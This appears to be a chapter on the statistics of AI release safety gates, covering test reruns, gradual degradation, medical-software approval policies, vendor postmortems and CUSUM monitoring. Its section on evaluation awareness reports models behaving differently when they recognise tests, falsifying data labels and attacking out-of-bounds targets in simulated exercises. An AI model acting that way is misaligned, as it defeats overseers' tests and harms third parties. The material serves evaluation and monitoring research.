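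A candidate can pass a gate by luck if the team keeps rerunning it. A candidate whose true safe-response rate is exactly 95% has about a 3.6% chance of passing on 400 prompts. Over ten runs, each on fresh prompts, its chance of passing at least once is about 30%. Unless a fault explains the first result, the team should combine the results of all runs instead of keeping the best.

Some reruns are necessary. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. Its change log gives the date and the reason. A release record should also keep the old scores, so that readers can see whether a correction raised or lowered them.

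Relabelling is the hardest change to judge because the new labels may well be right, as they might have been for GPT-5.5's hate score. If the record shows eight labels changed from unsafe to safe and none the other way, someone should ask how many of the responses originally labelled safe anyone read.

Automatic records make all of these changes easier to spot. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a gate for a small model that helps to produce its own training data. Like NVIDIA's tool, the gate treats a missing result as a failure. The record of each release includes the full gate report, the datasets and the training settings, and the system blocks attempts to overwrite it. The record covers only tests run through the gate, so a team could still test several versions elsewhere and submit the one that did best. To prevent that, someone outside the team has to hold the test prompts.

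### Models that recognise a test

Even a fresh, unchanged test can mislead if the model behaves differently during the test than it does in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers usually measure it by looking for signs of that recognition in the model's chain of thought. OpenAI also tracks a broader habit it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI suggests treating results affected by metagaming much like results from a contaminated test.

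Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found that at the second-highest reasoning setting reported, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because it expressed awareness of being tested so often and the testing lasted only three days.

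The effect on a score depends on how often the model recognises the test and how much better it then behaves. With a for the share of test conversations that the model recognises,

measured failure rate = a × (failure rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

Users mostly meet the second kind of behaviour. In the worst case, the model never fails when it recognises a test, so its failure rate with users is the measured rate divided by 1 − a. A measured rate of 1% would then imply these rates in use:

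| Share of tests recognised | Failure rate with users, worst case |
|---|---|
| 9.6% | 1.1% |
| 50.6% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 20% |

A perfect score is also weaker evidence when the model recognises test prompts. If it recognises half of 400 prompts, only about 200 show how it behaves with users. By the rule of three, a perfect score is then compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, rather than 0.75%.

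The Astra results don't show that the worst case is true. OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks provides a partial check. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. If Astra had been behaving well only for the test, its advantage should have shrunk when OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test. Instead, Astra received about 57% fewer flags than Sol in those tasks.

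The check has two weaknesses. Tasks that make no model suspicious may differ from the rest, perhaps by offering fewer temptations. The check also misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down, which is a growing concern with Astra because it has more control over its chain of thought than Sol has. For the same reason, training a model to stop mentioning tests would be a mistake, since it would lower the measured rate without making the tests more realistic.

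Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises that appeared to give it internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when the rules more explicitly put it off limits. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. The institute doesn't yet know whether Astra attacks only when it correctly judges the targets to be fake. If so, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The institute also notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds. A model that misbehaves only when it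 believes it is being tested can therefore still do real damage.

More realistic tests are the main remedy. In OpenAI's coding simulation, the model being tested continues a real task from the company's records while another model simulates the software tools' responses. When GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the method needs suitable records, and deliberately extreme tests can't look like ordinary use.

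For each category, the developer should report both the score and how often the candidate recognised that it was being tested, then check whether the candidate still meets the floor on the prompts it didn't recognise as tests. After release, the developer can compare the failure rate in live traffic with the rate in the simulation. A much higher live rate would suggest that the test results were misleading, though for a rare harm the comparison could take months.

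## How gradual degradation escapes a gate

A system can get much worse without ever failing its gate if each release loses only a little. Suppose the self-harm category in the running example starts with a true safe-response rate of 97%, and the gate's only rule is that the rate may drop by at most one percentage point from the previous release. If every release loses the full point, the rate falls to 91% after six releases, and the unsafe-response rate triples from 3% to 9%. This accumulation of small tolerated losses is called creep.

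An absolute floor of 95% would limit the damage here, because the third release, at 94%, would already fail it. The floor gives much less protection to a category that starts far above it. A category at 99.8% could go from two failures per thousand to 50 before it reached 95%.

Sampling error makes gradual degradation harder to detect. With 400 prompts per model, a regression test detects a drop from 97% to 96% only about 19% of the time. If six successive releases each lose one point and every comparison uses fresh prompts, all six pass the test about 37% of the time. Comparing the sixth release with the original, using the same number of prompts, would detect the six-point loss about 97% of the time.

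A non-inferiority test slows gradual degradation but doesn't stop it. The test usually blocks a release that loses the whole margin, but smaller losses can pass. With 4,000 prompts per model and a one-percentage-point margin, a candidate half a point worse than a 97% baseline passes about 35% of the time. It would pass more often in a larger test, because a half-point loss is within the margin.

### Which release to compare with

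The developer can compare each candidate with the previous release, the original release, or the best release so far. The best release is replaced as the baseline only after a proven improvement. The table below applies a one-point margin to six successive candidates and assumes that the original is at 97% and that measurements are free of error.

| Candidate's safe-response rate | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the original | Compared with the best proven release |
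|---|---|---|---|
| 96.2% | released | released | released |
| 95.4% | released | blocked | blocked |
| 98.5% | released | released | released |
| 97.7% | released | released | released |
| 96.9% | released | released | blocked |
| 96.1% | released | released | blocked |

The moving baseline blocks none of the candidates. The fixed original baseline keeps every release at 96% or better, but it allows later releases to undo an improvement. After the third candidate, the failure rate rises from 1.5% back to 3.9% without a breach. The best-release rule keeps most of the gain and ends with the 97.7% version in use.

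That rule works only if the improvement is real. On 400 prompts, a release with a true rate of 97% scores 98.5% or better about 4% of the time. A developer who trusted that score would raise the limit to 97.5%, above the release's true rate. The developer should therefore change the baseline only when a test shows that the new version is better, and should rerun the baseline in each comparison instead of relying on its old score.

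With ten categories, the best result in each may come from a different version, and perhaps no single version achieved all ten. A more realistic baseline is one actual release, used for every category and replaced only by a version that is proven better in at least one category and non-inferior in the rest.

Regulators have also had to choose a baseline. FDA asks for a comparison with both the original and the latest version. China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) uses the last registered version for updates that only add training data. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a statistically significant change in performance since the last registration makes the update a major one, which needs a new submission. Manufacturers handle minor updates themselves, and these don't move the baseline, so small losses add up until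 the total is large enough to detect. However, a change is less likely to be statistically significant in a small test, so a manufacturer who tests on fewer patients is more likely to avoid a review.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers met this problem first. If each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the one approved before it, every drug can pass while treatment gets steadily worse. Statisticians call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, studied whether the same thing would happen to diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They considered the risk greater than with drugs because software is so quick and easy to change. (Jean Feng also led the later study of test reuse described earlier.)

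Their simulated software had two measures, sensitivity and specificity. An update was acceptable relative to an older version if it was better on at least one measure and lost no more than five points on the other. They compared six policies:

- approve every update;
- keep the first version forever;
- test each update against the version in use, at a 5% significance level;
- test each update against the first version, also at 5%;
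- limit the expected number of bad approvals (BAC, for "bad approval count");
- limit bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements (BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios").

An approval is bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. Under this definition, gradual degradation, or creep, is an error even when each update was acceptable compared with the previous one.

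BAC limits how many bad approvals to expect within a window of time. BABR is for manufacturers who can tolerate an occasional drop as long as the software improves on average. It uses the notion of a benchmark, an approved version that has proved superior to the previous benchmark, and it limits two ratios:

- bad approvals ÷ (1 + new benchmarks)
- bad benchmarks ÷ (1 + new benchmarks)

Strictly, it limits the expected numerator divided by the expected denominator. The denominator of each ratio counts benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could easily inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions, each acceptable relative to the other, and collecting an approval every time.

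### Gate-keeping and alpha-investing

Both policies compare a candidate with the earlier approved versions one at a time, from oldest to newest, and stop at the first failure. This procedure, called gate-keeping, allows every comparison to use the full significance level, with no correction for the number of comparisons. To be approved wrongly, a candidate must pass the comparison with the first version relative to which it is unacceptable, and the chance of that is at most the significance level.

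Gate-keeping controls error across the comparisons for one candidate. A manufacturer that proposes updates for years must also control the total error across candidates, and Feng and colleagues use alpha-investing for this. Each candidate's tests use part of a fixed error allowance, and that part becomes available again once the tests are old enough to leave the window.

In the simulations, the allowance was 0.2, and the window covered the current period and the 15 before it. A manufacturer that proposed one update per period and divided the allowance evenly could test each update at a level of 0.2 ÷ 16, or about 1.3%, which is much stricter than the 5% of the simple policies. If the window never ended, the allowance would run out and later updates would have almost no chance of approval, which statisticians call "alpha-death". BABR also rewards success by increasing the allowance. One new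 benchmark within the window can double it from 0.2 to 0.4.

The tests use only patient data collected after the manufacturer has proposed the update, so the update can't have been trained on that data. However, an update may have to wait several periods for enough data.

### What the simulations found

The team ran each simulation 50 times. The sensitivity figures below come from the study's preprint (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019).

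| Policy | Steady decline: final version | Rise, then ups and downs: final version | Retraining on more data: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | – | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the version in use | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

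The first simulation was designed to cause creep. Over 200 periods, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each update was acceptable compared with the one before, but every two updates together made both measures 1.25 points worse. The policy that compared updates with the version in use let sensitivity fall by 7.3 points, more than the five points any single update could lose, so the share of sick patients missed rose by about a third. All the policies that compared updates with older versions kept the loss to about one point.

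The policy of comparing each new version with the first did badly in the second simulation, where updates improved for 15 periods and then alternated between worsening and improving every ten periods. The first version was so weak that almost any later one beat it. The policy approved about 43 versions and, at its worst, made about six bad approvals within one window. Comparing with the version in use worked well in this simulation. Each simple policy failed in one simulation, while BAC and BABR failed in neither.

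In the third simulation the manufacturer simply retrained a model as data accumulated, which is closer to ordinary practice. Every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95% sensitivity, but they took different times to get there. Feng and colleagues conclude that error control does not substantially hinder improvement. This is fair if the alternative is one of the simple tests, which averaged only about two points more. Compared with approving everything, though, patients would have had software with almost ten points less sensitivity on average, because the tests delayed the large early gains. (Approving everything is not a safe rule in general. In the steady decline it always ended with a useless classifier, so the table has no figure for it.)

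These results assume a constant patient population. The team also simulated a population in which versions changed rank over time, and BAC approved updates that were worse on average but looked better at the time. Sensitivity averaged 68.7% over the run, compared with 71.2% for the version that was never updated. The team therefore recommends tracking all past versions and checking that their ranking is stable before relying on either policy. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), covers the design of approval policies for data that change over time.

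The policies also can't control error forever without rejecting many good updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy. A developer of chat models could easily do the same by running a full comparison against the original release at fixed intervals. The rest of the method transfers less well. The study involved no language models, and an assistant with ten floors and a ceiling has 11 measures. If an update only had to improve on one of them, it could get slightly worse on the other ten.

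From December 2020, Feng worked with statisticians at FDA, the US regulator, on methods for the change plans it was then developing. FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* says the project aimed to approve updates safely while reusing a single test set, and to protect against decay in unchanged software. Such decay can happen when clinical practice shifts or a new disease such as COVID-19 appears, so keeping the old version is not automatically the safe choice.

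### When the test changes too

A developer can compare a release with an older one only if the two scores mean the same thing, and often they don't. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that the company's policies, graders, datasets and evaluations change over time, so readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra contains the same warning.

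The effect can be large. Claude Mythos Preview scored 94% on an earlier version of Anthropic's test of long conversations about self-harm and 70% on a later version. A new model that scored 80% on the later version would look 14 points worse if compared with Mythos Preview's old score, although it would be ten points better on the same version.

Both companies address this by retesting an earlier model alongside the new one. That makes each pair of scores comparable, but the baseline moves. In its safety tests, OpenAI compares the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. That comparison would not show a loss that occurred between the launch of GPT-5.5 Instant and June. For health questions, the same card also gives scores for GPT-5.3 Instant, so readers can follow the trend over three generations.

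Linking the pairs by adding up the differences between cards is unreliable because the errors accumulate too. If each comparison has a standard error of 1.3 points, the sum of six independent comparisons has a standard error of 1.3 × √6, or about 3.2 points, so even a six-point fall would be hard to tell from noise. If the prompts or the grader changed along the way, a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another, and the sum has no clear meaning.

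In OpenAI's extremism results, for example, GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 Thinking, as described earlier. In August, GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse than its predecessor on extremist requests that included images. In September, GPT-6 Sol scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on the text version, though OpenAI found that drop statistically insignificant. The three comparisons involve different models and two kinds of test, so they don't establish a downward trend, but gradual degradation would also produce a run of small drops. Testing GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-6 Sol with the same prompts and grader would show whether performance fell between those two models.

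An unchanged test can also become unreliable because the models change. OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for answer length, since longer answers tend to score higher. GPT-6 Sol scored 53.2 after adjustment, down from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its answers were about 45% shorter. OpenAI says answers that short fall outside the range it used to calibrate the adjustment. Some of the 3.8-point drop may come from the formula rather than worse advice, but the score alone isn't enough to tell how much.

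The remedy is to run old models, including the original release and the latest, on the new test. OpenAI did part of this in September 2026, when it revised five of its alignment evaluations and rescored Astra on the new versions. If the developer runs both models on both tests when it switches, it can also see whether the same model scores higher on each.

The other half of the remedy is a frozen set of prompts, which the developer runs on every release with the same grader and settings. Even with 200 prompts per category, comparing a release with the original would detect the fall from 97% to 91% about 82% of the time. The developer must keep the set out of training and everyday development, because repeated use makes a test less informative. The set will also become outdated as attacks and policies change, so it can show a trend but can't replace the current test.

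Graders are harder to freeze, particularly if the grader is another company's model and that company retires it. If the developer has saved the original release's answers, a new grader can score them alongside the candidate's without anyone rerunning the original release. New prompts do require running the original release, and a company that only rents access to that model may no longer be able to run it.

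### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

Two postmortems from Anthropic show how a service can get worse without failing its tests. The first covers the routing error and the word-selection fault described earlier, and a third fault that corrupted the output. All three were live at once in late August and early September 2025.

The routing error began on August 5 and at first affected only 0.8% of requests, too few to show up clearly in an average. If misrouted requests scored 60% on some test and the rest scored 90%, the average would fall by 0.24 points at first and by 4.8 points at the peak, when 16% of requests were misrouted. Some users were affected much more than the average suggests, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type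 of server.

The output corruption began on August 25 with a misconfiguration on one type of server. The misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to words that rarely belonged, so the answer to an English question might include Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic rolled the change back on September 2.

The fault in word selection dates back to at least December 2024, when engineers added a workaround because the system sometimes dropped the most probable word. They removed the workaround in the August 2025 rewrite because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable words. This fault appeared only in certain configurations, and could come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on.

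Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation. It gives several reasons why detection took so long:

- Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores held up.
- The evaluations were noisy, and the company relied on them too heavily.
- Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, which together looked like random decline.
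- Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

The routing error stayed rare until August 29, more than three weeks after it began, so early trials with small groups of users could detect few cases of it. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

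### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The second postmortem covers three changes to Claude Code and related products. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort on most tasks, but the waits were much shorter. Users noticed the loss of intelligence, and most stayed on the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. The company reversed the change on April 7.

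The tests measured a small loss, which the company knowingly accepted in exchange for speed, and gradual degradation begins with decisions like this.

On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change to save money on sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The change was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug cleared it on every later turn. Claude kept working while it steadily lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

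The last change, shipped on April 16, was the message length limit described earlier. It was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in the final answer. To find the damage, the company removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and tested each version. The 3% drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The length limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, which is another way small edits can add up.

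Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the same build as the public. It also promised a gradual rollout for any change that might reduce intelligence, along with a soak period, a set time in limited use before wider release.

### What carries over to safety

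Both postmortems are about quality, and neither reports that Claude gave more harmful answers. A model that writes worse code may refuse dangerous requests as reliably as before, so the 3% drop is not evidence of a safety regression.

The ways the faults escaped do carry over to safety gates. None of the six changes that caused trouble across the two episodes was a new model, so a gate that runs only for new models would have missed them all. A fault in 0.8% of requests would be just as hard to see in an average safety score. The change in reasoning effort shows how a new default can move most users to a setting that the safety tests may not have covered. OpenAI guards against this by testing at the lowest reasoning setting, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

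Detection does not carry over nearly as well, because in both cases it depended on complaints. Programmers notice and report code that fails. Someone who asked for help with a weapon and got it will not report the problem, and someone in a crisis may not recognise that the advice was bad. Users do complain about over-refusal, because it annoys them. A developer who relies on feedback will therefore hear about false positives much sooner than about missed harm, and may loosen the system in response.

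### When the traffic changes

A change in the mix of requests can push a system over its false-positive ceiling even if the model, the prompt and the servers stay the same. In an earlier example, the assistant refused 45% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects such as medication doses. These made up 1% of the total, so its overall false-positive rate was 0.45%. If a pharmacy chain adopts the assistant and the sensitive share rises to 2%, the overall rate doubles to 0.9%, which is over the 0.5% ceiling.

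A change in the traffic mix can also hide a real decline. If the sensitive share falls to 0.5% while a new release refuses 80% of those requests, the overall rate is 0.4%, which looks like an improvement. Separate ceilings for each category address both problems, because a change in the mix does not alter the rate within a category. Even a developer with only an overall ceiling can count the requests in each category every week without judging whether the refusals were right.

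Change within a category is harder to detect. People invent new slang for drugs, a news story sets off thousands of innocent questions about a poison, or a new way of disguising harmful requests spreads online. The old test prompts still produce the same scores, so only fresh samples of real traffic will reveal the problem.

### Canary releases and sampled review

A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users while the rest keep the old one. Users should be assigned at random, and both versions should run at the same time. A developer who compares this week's canary with last month's traffic can't separate the effect of the release from a change in what people ask.

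Canaries are good at finding common problems but not rare ones. Suppose the new version goes to users who send 50,000 harmless requests. At a refusal rate of 0.5%, the developer expects 250 refusals, give or take about 16. A true rate of 0.7% would produce about 350, which is far outside the normal range. But at the self-harm rates assumed earlier for OpenAI's online experiment, a canary of this size would produce an average of 0.5 bad answers from the old version and 1 from a version twice as bad, which is too few for any test to tell the two versions apart reliably.

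A canary also has to run long enough for the fault to occur. The March 26 bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a quick trial with fresh sessions would have missed it.

For rare harms, people need to read conversations after the release. Because an automatic grader misses some failures, they should sample both the conversations it flags and those it passes, and weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose there are 100,000 conversations about self-harm in a month, the grader flags 2,000, and reviewers read 200 from each group:

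| Group | Conversations | Unsafe among the 200 read | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 60 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 1 | 490 |

The estimate is 1,090 unsafe conversations, or about 1.1%, and nearly half of them come from the group that the grader had passed. That half is very uncertain, because one failure in 200 is compatible with anything from about a dozen unsafe conversations to 2,700. The reviewers should therefore spend most of their extra time on that group.

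### A cumulative-sum chart

Weekly samples are usually too small for one bad week to prove much, but several slightly bad weeks in a row can. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. With x for the number of unsafe responses found this week, the rule is

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + x − k)

The constant k is an allowance for normal failures. The sum rises in weeks when failures exceed k and falls in weeks when they are below it, but it never drops below zero, so a long good period can't offset later harm. An alarm sounds when the sum reaches a preset level, h.

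Suppose reviewers read 200 random self-harm conversations a week. The normal failure rate is 1%, or two a week, and the developer wants to know if it doubles to 2%, or four a week. A natural allowance is halfway between, so k = 3. With h = 5, the chart might look like this:

| Week | Unsafe responses | Minus the allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
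| 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | +1 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | +2 | 5 (alarm) |

No single week looks alarming, since a healthy system produces five or more failures in about 5% of weeks. But the last four weeks contain 17 failures in 800 conversations, about twice the normal rate.

If failures follow a binomial distribution, the chart takes an average of about five weeks to sound an alarm after the failure rate doubles. A simpler rule that sounds an alarm after any week with seven or more failures takes about nine weeks, with a similar number of false alarms.

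Even when nothing has changed, this chart gives a false alarm about every 197 weeks. A developer who runs one chart for each of ten categories will get a false alarm roughly every 20 weeks. Raising h from 5 to 8 makes false alarms about ten times rarer but lengthens the average delay in detecting a real doubling from five weeks to about eight. The developer could keep h at 5 for self-harm, where three more weeks of harm matter most, and use 8 for milder categories.

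An alarm is a reason to investigate. Its likely causes include a worse model, a new grader, and a change in traffic. The developer should decide beforehand who will investigate, how long they will have, and whether to return to the previous version during the investigation.

The chart has the same weakness as a gate if the team keeps updating its normal rate. Suppose six releases each add about 0.17 percentage points to the failure rate, taking it from 1% to 2%. A chart that keeps 1% as its normal rate will eventually sound an alarm. If the team recalculates the normal rate after every release, each small increase is built into that rate, and the chart may never sound an alarm.
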